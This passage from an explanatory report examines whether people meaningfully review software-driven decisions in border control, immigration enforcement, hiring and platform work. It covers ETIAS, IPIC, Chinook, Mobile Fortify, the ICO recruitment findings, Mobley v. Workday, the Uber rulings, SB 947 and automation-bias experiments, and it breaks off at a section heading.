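The EU plans a similar process for people who can visit without a visa, such as British and American tourists. Under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), they will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to travel to 30 European countries. Software will check each application against EU databases, including those for visas, wanted people, border crossings and criminal records, according to the official *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026).

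ETIAS will also apply screening rules. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, decides which characteristics serve as risk indicators for illegal immigration, threats to security or high epidemic risk, and a separate board assesses the effects on fundamental rights. Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the software will grant permission automatically if it finds no hits. If there is a hit, staff of the central unit will check that it concerns the applicant, and officials in a member state will then decide. They must not refuse someone automatically because of a hit on the risk indicators.

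The software can therefore approve an application on its own, but only a person can refuse one. That protects applicants better than a system that refuses people automatically, though much depends on how officials handle a hit that is only a forecast. A reviewer can establish whether an applicant is the person in a police alert. It is much harder to check whether a tourist will overstay, and the official may have little evidence except the profile that produced the hit.

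Nobody has yet applied through ETIAS. The February 2026 information pack listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among common media mistakes and gave the launch date as the last quarter of 2026. By July the launch had been delayed to 2027 at the earliest (McCarthy, 2026, *Europe Delays Start of ETIAS Until at Least 2027*). On 12 August the EU's official website still gave no launch date (Colhoun, 2026, *ETIAS Stays Offline as EU Holds Back Launch Date*).

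### The Home Office tool that recommends cases

Britain's Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or for enforcement action, which can lead to deportation. The campaign group Privacy International learned how IPIC works only after a year of freedom of information requests, as it explains in *Automating the hostile environment*. IPIC is part of what the Home Office calls its Business Rules programme, so it appears to apply rules that officials have written.

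A caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to explain why in writing, but can accept one without giving a reason. Privacy International objects to this arrangement. When journalists asked about it in 2024, the Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and weighs each case on its merits.

Both statements can be true. Suppose reading a file takes ten minutes and writing an explanation takes another ten. A caseworker who is sure that a recommendation is wrong will probably write the explanation, but one who only has doubts and faces a long queue saves ten minutes by clicking "accept". The Home Office may have a sensible reason for wanting explanations of rejections, since they can help its staff correct bad rules. But if caseworkers record reasons only when they disagree, nobody can later tell whether they considered a recommendation or accepted it without checking.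 The CJEU avoided this problem for air passengers by requiring units to document every review, whatever the result. Requiring a sentence of explanation for each acceptance would do much the same for IPIC, though caseworkers might soon start copying and pasting it.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator, the ICO, about IPIC and a second tool, which supports reviews of the electronic tagging of migrants. The group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that people appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they know too little about the tools to challenge them. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint is 94 pages long, and the ICO could ban the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully. The ICO had upheld an earlier complaint by the group about GPS tagging of asylum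 seekers.

The Home Office had already withdrawn one sorting tool, a "streaming" system that from 2015 rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by the applicant's nationality. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny and refused more of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, brought a judicial review, arguing that the tool discriminated and created a feedback loop. If officers examine people from one country more suspiciously, they will find more reasons to refuse them, and the higher refusal rate then seems to justify the suspicion.

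The Home Office promised to redesign the process and stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule, so the case set no precedent. The tool had been challenged even though officers made the final decision on every application. The immigration law website EIN reports that IPIC bases its recommendations on data that includes ethnicity. Outsiders would need to know how its rules use this data to judge whether it discriminates, since using the data does not prove that it does.

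### Chinook and the officer who "made the decision"

Canada's courts have considered more directly whether an official's signature settles the matter. Immigration officers there use Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that presents information from the immigration department's case files in a more convenient form. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Lawyers for refused applicants suspect that it influences decisions more than the department says.

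In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023 FC 464), an officer in Ankara had refused a work permit for entrepreneurs and self-employed people because he was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada when the permit expired. The applicant argued that the decision relied on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, although he accepted, in the passage that BC Injury Law reproduces, that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. That goes further than the department's own description of the tool. Justice Brown called the use of artificial intelligence "irrelevant" (quoted by CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers) because an officer had decided and the court's task was to judge whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

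The judge's approach has some merit because the applicant can win without proving anything about software. If an officer overlooks a bank statement, the refusal may be unreasonable whether a spreadsheet hid the statement or the officer was tired. The approach also prevents the government from blaming the tool, since the officer has to defend the refusal as his own.

But a court that reviews one file at a time can miss a tool's effect across many. Imagine 1,000 borderline applications, any of which an officer could reasonably approve or refuse. Officers working alone approve 600. Officers who see a warning beside each name approve 400. The warnings have led to 200 more refusals, yet each refusal comes with defensible reasons, and a judge would find nothing wrong with any of them. The judge also wouldn't see if the warnings went mostly to one nationality. The department says Chinook issues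 no recommendations, so the example may not describe it. But the reasoning in *Haghshenas* would apply equally to a tool that does, as long as an officer made the final decision.

Later applicants also had trouble proving how the tool had affected them. In *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), the court's record lacked the Chinook spreadsheets because the department had not kept them. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and did not resolve the problem of the missing spreadsheets, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports that in a more recent case the court dismissed concerns about Chinook as speculation because the applicant had no "clear evidence" that it had replaced the officer's judgement. An applicant can hardly produce such evidence if the department deletes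 the spreadsheets and need not explain the tool. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the tool, in its discussion of *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024 FC 1554).

The Canadian court looked no further than whether an officer had made the decision. The CJEU also wanted a person to decide, but it asked what that person had checked, by what criteria, and whether the software's results discriminated. Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions* describes most of the larger questions as unresolved, including how far officials can delegate decisions to software and whether courts will look into its biases.

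### Student records in the United States

In spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States, ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database of police records. The search produced some 6,400 hits, a government official testified in a federal court in Washington that April. ICE then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that universities and the government use to track foreign students. Many universities told the students to stop working or attending classes, and some students left the country because they feared arrest.

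Many of the hits probably concerned the right person, but officials drew the wrong conclusions from them. The FBI's database includes arrests that never led to a conviction, and Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, lost his record because of a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. His file showed this, but the judge in his case, Ana Reyes, criticised officials for acting without looking at individual students. A review like the one the CJEU requires, in which an employee checks whether a hit justifies action, would have taken a few minutes per student.

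Government lawyers argued in some of the cases that terminating a SEVIS record did not by itself end a student's legal right to be in the country. If so, ICE could say it had only changed a database entry, and universities could say they had only followed it. Students across the country sued, and dozens of judges ordered ICE to restore records while the cases continued. On 25 April 2025 the government announced that it would reactivate the records until it had a new policy. Because so many students were affected at once, they could see that a common process was behind the terminations. Someone refused a single work permit usually cannot see whether others were treated the same way.

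### Mobile Fortify, a face search on the street

ICE agents can also search for a person on the spot with an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in the databases of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. NEC, whose software also runs the cameras in the London railway trial, developed the app, according to Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026). Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025.

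DHS says the app is lawful, uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*. But the same article puts the app's database at about 200 million photographs. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in every ten million, a search of that many photographs would return about 20 wrong candidates on average. The government databases behind the app are much larger, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026), though agents may not search all of them every time.

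In the best-known error, agents scanned a woman during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate across 100,000 uses. But the agents could see this error only because the two names conflicted, and a single wrong name would not have alerted them.

*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee. He said ICE officials had told his side that a match in the app was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could disregard evidence of American citizenship, even a birth certificate. If this is accurate, ICE has reversed the usual police rule that a match needs supporting evidence, since a match now overrides other evidence. The practice also conflicts with how the software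 works, because the app cannot verify who somebody is, according to the press investigation quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*.

People cannot refuse a scan, according to an internal DHS document, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago describes agents who stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a school. One said he was 16 and a citizen but did not have his school ID. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face. If the allegation is correct, his photograph could stay on file until he is 31. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* contrasts this with airports, where citizens can decline a face scan and, if they agree to one, the government keeps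 the picture only until it has confirmed their identity.

Illinois and Chicago argue that Congress never gave DHS the power to collect biometric data in this way. They also accuse the department of abandoning its own safeguards, including a 2023 directive on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* reports that DHS told the Washington Post the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on access, use and retention. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill in January 2026 to ban such apps except at official border crossings.

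In the Oregon lawsuit *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, which concerns arrests more than software, agents testified that they used an app called Elite, which maps where people with an "immigration nexus" live. The term could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including people who had since become citizens. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, one witness conceded that the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Agents watched an apartment complex in Woodburn, checked number plates, and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving.

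On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction. He found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests, because federal law allows agents to arrest someone without a warrant only if they judge that person likely to escape before they can get one. Agents must make that judgement about the individual themselves and cannot substitute a dot on a map or a face match, so he did not have to decide how accurate an app must be. The ruling offers less protection to someone whom agents scan and let go, or whom they arrest with a warrant that rests on a false match.

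A version of Mobile Fortify for local police showed officers only an instruction to release the person they had scanned or contact ICE, with no details about the person, according to a February briefing by Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights group. An officer who sees only that instruction has nothing to review. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that by June ICE was planning to offer its face recognition to thousands of local officers.

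Data that ICE holds about people can also feed into screening by Customs and Border Protection, according to court documents from Maine described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). A mistake by an agent on the street could then cause trouble for a traveller at an airport years later, with an officer who doesn't know where the mistake came from.

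### Why mistakes at borders are hard to correct

People who are refused entry or a visa usually have weaker rights than people accused of a crime. A foreigner refused a Canadian work permit needs the Federal Court's permission to bring a case, and if he wins, the judge will normally send the application to another officer instead of granting the permit. Most people refused a British visitor visa have no right of appeal, and American courts rarely review a consulate's refusal. The EU's Court of Justice stressed that passenger screening must not jeopardise the right of entry of people who have free movement within the EU, but most visitors from outside the EU have no comparable right.

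An applicant abroad may also be unable to use the rights he has. He has to find and pay a lawyer in a country he cannot enter, and by the time a court rules, the university place or job may have gone to someone else. Many people will apply again or give up instead, so the number of successful challenges is a poor measure of how often officials are wrong.

Governments are also more secretive about immigration controls than about most other decisions. The Home Office argues that people could "game" its tools if they knew how they worked, and in November 2024 the ICO allowed it to withhold parts of its documents on IPIC under an exemption for immigration controls. The argument is somewhat convincing for the rules themselves, because smugglers who knew which itineraries raise an alert would choose others. It is much less convincing for the number of recommendations that caseworkers reject or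 the instructions for reviewing them. The EU published the share of passenger hits that proved wrong, and this probably did not help traffickers.

Published figures can leave a traveller unable to tell whether facial recognition software led to a stop. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* covers cameras at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, and also includes deployments in February 2026. The cameras scanned about 10,260 faces and raised two alerts, neither of which the table lists as incorrect. But on two occasions in February, the table shows an intervention and an arrest or other outcome with no alert. These entries may be clerical errors, or officers may have stopped people for unrelated reasons.

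Officials may never discover that a refusal was wrong. When they admit someone who then overstays, the mistake can appear in their records, but someone they refuse has no chance to prove that he would have gone home on time, so the refusal doesn't look like a mistake. An agency that adjusts its risk rules using these records will learn mostly from the people it wrongly let in, and will tend to become stricter. It could correct for this by approving a random sample of low-stakes borderline applications and checking how many of those visitors left on time, though ministers might find it hard to defend admitting the ones who overstayed.

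## Who decides when software ranks applicants and suspends workers?

Employers, like visa offices, seldom find out that they turned away the wrong person, because a good applicant they reject goes to work for somebody else. Many employers now use software to choose which applications a recruiter will read. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have used software to pick out drivers whose accounts they then close. These companies usually say that a person makes the final decision, and several courts and regulators have examined what that person did.

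### How an application reaches a recruiter

Suppose 1,200 people apply for one job. The software rejects the 200 who state on the form that they are not allowed to work in the country. It scores the other 1,000 on how well they suit the job and ranks them. The recruiter has time to open only the top 50 applications. She invites 10 people to an interview, and the hiring manager appoints one.

| Stage | People rejected | Who considered them individually |
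|---|---|---|
| Screening question | 200 | Nobody |
| Ranking and cut-off | 950 | Nobody |
| Recruiter reads the top 50 | 40 | The recruiter |
| Interview | 9 | The hiring manager |

The recruiter has made no decision about the 950 applicants. She can't have judged applicant 612 unsuitable, since she doesn't know who he is. If she later selects all 950 names and clicks "reject", she is only sending the emails. *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers that they review applications* (2026), from the job board College Recruiter, uses the same numbers to argue that the software, not the recruiter, chose which applications to review.

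Reviewing the top 50 applicants more carefully would not help the other 950. The recruiter can correct only the scores that are too high, because she doesn't review anyone ranked below the top 50. An auditor who read the files of the 40 highly ranked people she rejected would still conclude that she thinks for herself. If 30 of the 1,000 applicants would be excellent and the software ranks 10 of them in the top 50, the employer loses the other 20 even if she picks exactly those 10 for interview.

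*Humanless Resources*, published by Privacy International in July 2026, reports that in a test of two recruitment platforms, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also reports that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than ones written by people, even though the AI CVs lacked obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample, but if a recruiter sees only the top fifty applicants, and the fiftieth and fifty-first are a fraction of a point apart, that sort of variation could decide which of them the recruiter sees.

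Employers can reasonably defend ranking by saying that nobody could read every application. One company described by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At two minutes each, one person would need about 333 hours to read them, or nearly nine working weeks. A recruiter who read applications in order of arrival until she ran out of time would ignore just as many people, and for a worse reason. Ranking may therefore be fairer than the realistic alternative. But this is an argument for letting software decide, and many employers deny that their software does.

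### What the UK regulator found

The ICO published its findings on recruitment, *Recruitment rewired*, on 31 March 2026. They draw on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The law firm Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* puts the number at 37.

Most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions. They typically required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, and they argued that this was meaningful human review. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions, because managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In one case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager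 is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although he clicks the button for greens and reds alike, the ICO considers that he properly reviewed the greens but that the software rejected the reds.

The regulator therefore asks whether a person took part in the decision about each candidate at each stage, not in the process as a whole. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* goes through a pipeline much like the one above. If the software emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark, those decisions are solely automated. So are the rejections of people above the mark if a manager turns them down without considering their applications, but a decision made after a face-to-face interview is not solely automated.

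A yes/no screening question, which recruiters call a "kill question", does not count either. The ICO reasons that the software is only enforcing a rule that a person set, without evaluating the candidate. The distinction is sensible but imperfect, because a person also sets the pass mark for a scored test. The difference is that an applicant can tell that answering "no" ruled him out, but can't see how a personality test turned his answers into 58 out of 100. A kill question can still do harm if it is badly worded or asks for a qualification that the job does not need.

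The ICO accepts that employers' own staff choose the qualities the software looks for and how much weight each gets. It says this isn't enough, because those choices come long before anyone applies and so can't alter the result for a particular person.

The ICO gave employers two options. They can make sure that someone with the authority and training to disagree with the software considers every candidate. Or they can accept that the software decides, tell applicants so, and let them challenge a rejection and have a person review it. The second option is lawful because Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in 2025. In the example, reading the other 950 applications at two minutes each would take the recruiter about 32 hours. If 5% of those applicants asked for a review, she would have 48 applications to read, which would take under two hours. Most employers will probably find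 the second option cheaper, though it helps only applicants who know about the software and take the trouble to challenge a rejection.

Few applicants would have known enough about the software to complain. The ICO's *Key findings* describes privacy notices that gave only general information about it or referred readers to another company's policy. Many employers had not fully assessed their results for bias, though a few reviewed them regularly. In its announcement, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO asked employers to test for bias regularly and to consider doing so monthly. It wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and all promised to act on its recommendations.

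The report is not an audit. It names no employers and involved no search for applicants who had been harmed. The employers volunteered, so they may well be more careful than most. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, which found that 37% automated rejections entirely, but the survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks.

EU regulators are also starting to question the use of AI in recruitment. Spain's data protection authority has warned a company about its plan to rank CVs with AI software, which the company described as a support tool. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports the authority's view that the reviewer must reach an independent conclusion, without the score determining it in advance. The warning carries no penalty. The European Data Protection Board has also chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated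 enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Mobley v. Workday

The ICO directed most of its demands at employers. In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday tests whether the provider can also be held responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, and other applicants have joined him. They allege that Workday's software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability.

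Their main legal theory is disparate impact, which does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are over 40, and the top 50 includes 15 of them and 35 younger people. The recruiter then reads applications from 3% of the older group and 7% of the younger group. If a gap like this persists across enough cases to rule out chance, the defendant has to justify the practice that causes it.

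Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so his claim would normally fail. But the statutes also cover an employer's agents. Mobley argues that Workday is an agent because employers gave it a traditional part of hiring, choosing whom to reject and whom to advance. An outside recruiter who threw away every application from people over 40 could be liable as an agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted that the theory could apply to software. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from a spreadsheet that mechanically applies the employer's own criteria. The ICO later drew a similar line between a score and a kill question.

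According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge was partly concerned that if only employers could be liable, a software provider could discriminate on behalf of thousands of them without being accountable to any applicant. The firm expects the ruling to expand providers' liability considerably.

Most of the later rulings concern who may sue and under which laws. Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* lists most of the ones from 2026.

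| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The judge dismisses the first complaint but lets Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | The agent theory may proceed; she dismisses the claims that Workday is an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally |
| 16 May 2025 | Applicants over 40 may join the age claim as a group, for the time being |
| 6 March 2026 | Applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims over age; some state and disability claims need amending |
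| 29 May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias-testing data |
| 22 June 2026 | The California claims and one amended disability claim may proceed |
| Early July 2026 | Workday may not appeal the age ruling before the case is over |

None of these rulings finds that the software discriminates. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". The order did settle, for now, that job applicants can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can, so Workday may well raise the matter again on appeal.

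The June ruling could affect other providers. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. The judge disagreed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software at its California headquarters. A rejected applicant in Ohio might therefore be able to rely on California law.

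Workday's defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. It also says that its software considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for bias. In 2025 the judge answered the argument about customers by noting that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The applicants have not been able to examine the claim about bias testing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that a magistrate judge treated the test data as covered by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. If other courts follow her, a company that has its lawyers run its bias tests can tell the public about the testing while keeping the results from people who sue it.

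In September 2026 the applicants asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of everyone Workday's tools had affected. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the existing group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday argued that no common evidence shows that it makes decisions for its customers, and that most customers had never used one of the three features at issue, the one that compares the skills on a CV with those in the advertisement. The judge plans a hearing in March 2027.

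This is probably Workday's best argument, because the effect of a score depends on what the employer does with it. If one employer reads only the top 50 applications and another reads all 1,000, the same low score ends an application at the first and may make no difference at the second. The court would then have to examine each employer separately, and few applicants could afford to pursue such a case. But for applicants the first employer never considered, the argument only moves the blame to that employer, which may reply that it relied on Workday's software.

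Applicants can expect little help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional, according to National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*. Private claims like Mobley's can continue, and California, Illinois and New Jersey have written disparate impact into their own laws.

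### Treating a score as a credit report

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another provider, Eightfold, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act rather than discrimination law. The 1970 act is best known for letting people see and correct their credit records, but it also covers reports about someone's character or personal characteristics that a company compiles for employers. According to the complaint, Eightfold gathers information about applicants, scores them from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job, and sells the results to employers, much as a credit agency sells reports to banks.

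If the court agrees, an employer will need an applicant's written permission before obtaining a score. Before rejecting an applicant because of the score, the employer will have to send them a copy of it and a summary of their rights, and the applicant will be able to dispute mistakes with Eightfold. In the example, 950 people would learn that they had a score and what it was. They wouldn't have to show how the software treats older or Black applicants as a group, which is the expensive part of a case like Mobley's.

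It is unclear whether Eightfold is enough like a credit agency for the statute to apply. The company denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information from applicants and its customers. Arguably, an employer that scores its own application forms with rented software is just reading its own files, and the software's supplier is no more a credit agency than a company that sells spreadsheets. The plaintiffs have a stronger case if Eightfold adds data from elsewhere or uses what it learned about other people to evaluate applicants. In 2024 the federal consumer protection bureau said that scores for workers can be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

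### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

People who already have work can lose it through a similar process. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers worked in Britain and Portugal, but Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted to know what they had supposedly done, and EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

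Uber replied that the decisions were not automated, because specialists in Kraków had examined the signals and at least two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021. The appeal judges rejected it, finding that the human involvement appeared little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side to the people who decided. The court concluded that Uber had to explain to the drivers the main factors behind the decisions. It was not persuaded that trade secrets justified withholding that explanation.

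A conversation with the driver can provide evidence that a second employee would not find in the data. Suppose the software reports that a driver's phone was in two places at once. The driver may have been cheating, or the phone may have been faulty. Two employees in Kraków who look at the same location data will probably agree with each other and with the software in either case, much as the detectives in Maryland agreed about Kimberlee Williams's photographs. The driver could produce a repair bill showing that the phone was faulty.

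The judges also made Uber prove that its employees had done something useful. In Canada, by contrast, the immigration department could rely on an officer having made the decision, and applicants needed evidence that the software had influenced it. Uber knew who its reviewers were and what they had looked at, and the drivers had no way to find out. Putting the burden of proof on the company therefore seems fairer, and it gives companies a reason to keep records of their reviews.

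Ola's case concerned smaller decisions, including deductions from drivers' pay and a score for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Ola had to explain the main criteria for these too. In both cases, the drivers won the right to information they could use to argue about whether they had committed fraud, but neither ruling decided that question.

### The EU's rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, turns some of the principles behind the Amsterdam rulings into specific duties. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as taxi driving and food delivery. Its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees, which matters because many platforms insist that their drivers and couriers are self-employed.

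Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does comparable harm. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without that protection, even a well-qualified employee might approve every suspension because overruling the software would hurt her own record. The Uber judges did not have to consider that problem.

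The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and access to someone who can discuss the decision with him. He can then ask the platform to review the decision, and it has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it cannot. These rules could still allow the sort of review Uber described, because a platform could say that an employee made the decision even if she only approved the software's suggestion. But the platform would have to give reasons, and a stock sentence about "suspicious activity" would show that the employee had considered very little.

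Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline may have trouble using it, because EU law does not generally allow people to enforce a directive directly against a private company. He would still have the data protection rights that the Uber drivers relied on.

### California's law on dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which its supporters call the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer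 may not use it. The employee must receive a notice that discloses the software's role and names a contact, and can request a description of the personal data the software used.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, which may overstate the duty. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer can use personnel records or interviews, but can also use the information the output was based on. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer as too slow because her scanner kept failing. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find few scans and may think he has corroborated the output. He would learn that the scanner had been failing if he asked her what happened.

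The duty to corroborate will also depend heavily on what "primarily" means. An employer could avoid the duty by saying the software was only one factor among several, and most of the employers the ICO spoke to sincerely believed something similar about their own tools.

State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, had proposed a broader version in 2025. It covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissal, and would usually have required employers to warn people before using the software. Newsom vetoed it, partly because of what he called its "unfocused notification" requirements, which would have applied even to harmless tools. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes the new bill as an answer to his objections.

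Employers remained unhappy with the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the association as part of a coalition that opposed it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from a firm that represents employers, calls the duties significant and notes that they add to existing rules. The duties do add costs, but these should be modest for companies that already investigate before firing people. They fall mostly on companies that don't, whose practices the law is meant to change.

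The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, declared victory when Newsom signed it, but unions got less than the 2025 bill offered. The new law does not cover hiring, so an applicant whom software ranks 51st gains nothing from it. The 2025 bill would also have protected independent contractors, who include most of California's ride-hailing drivers. If Uber closes a driver's account in Los Angeles, SB 947 will probably not require anyone to corroborate the software's suspicion, whereas the EU's directive requires a person to make the decision even if the driver is self-employed.

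## Why do people accept a wrong output, and when do they resist it?

California will require managers to corroborate a software output before they dismiss someone, but this protects the employee only if the manager notices when the output is wrong. The EU's AI Act, which explicitly mentions automation bias, also relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists first tested how well people do this in simulated aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since tested it with passport photographs, CVs and school marks. Reviewers in these experiments accepted many wrong outputs, sometimes because they did not check and sometimes because they checked and could not see the mistake. People also reject correct outputs, which an agency can overlook if it worries only about blind trust.

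### Errors of commission and omission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who used a simple flight simulator with and without a computerised aid. It distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The detectives who accepted the face match with Kimberlee Williams made this kind of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks an excellent applicant because the software ranked him 612th.

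Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, describes how 80 students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. There were 100 such events. For half the students, an automated aid announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

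Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, though they could have seen from the instruments that these were wrong. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

According to *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid gave more correct responses on average than those without it.

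| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped a little on many events but did a lot of harm on a few. If it had failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, and the students had relied on it just as much, it would have had no overall benefit. A police force with similar results could truthfully say that its officers make fewer mistakes with the software than without it, but a person wrongly flagged by the software would have been safer with an officer who didn't have it.

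### Why people stop checking

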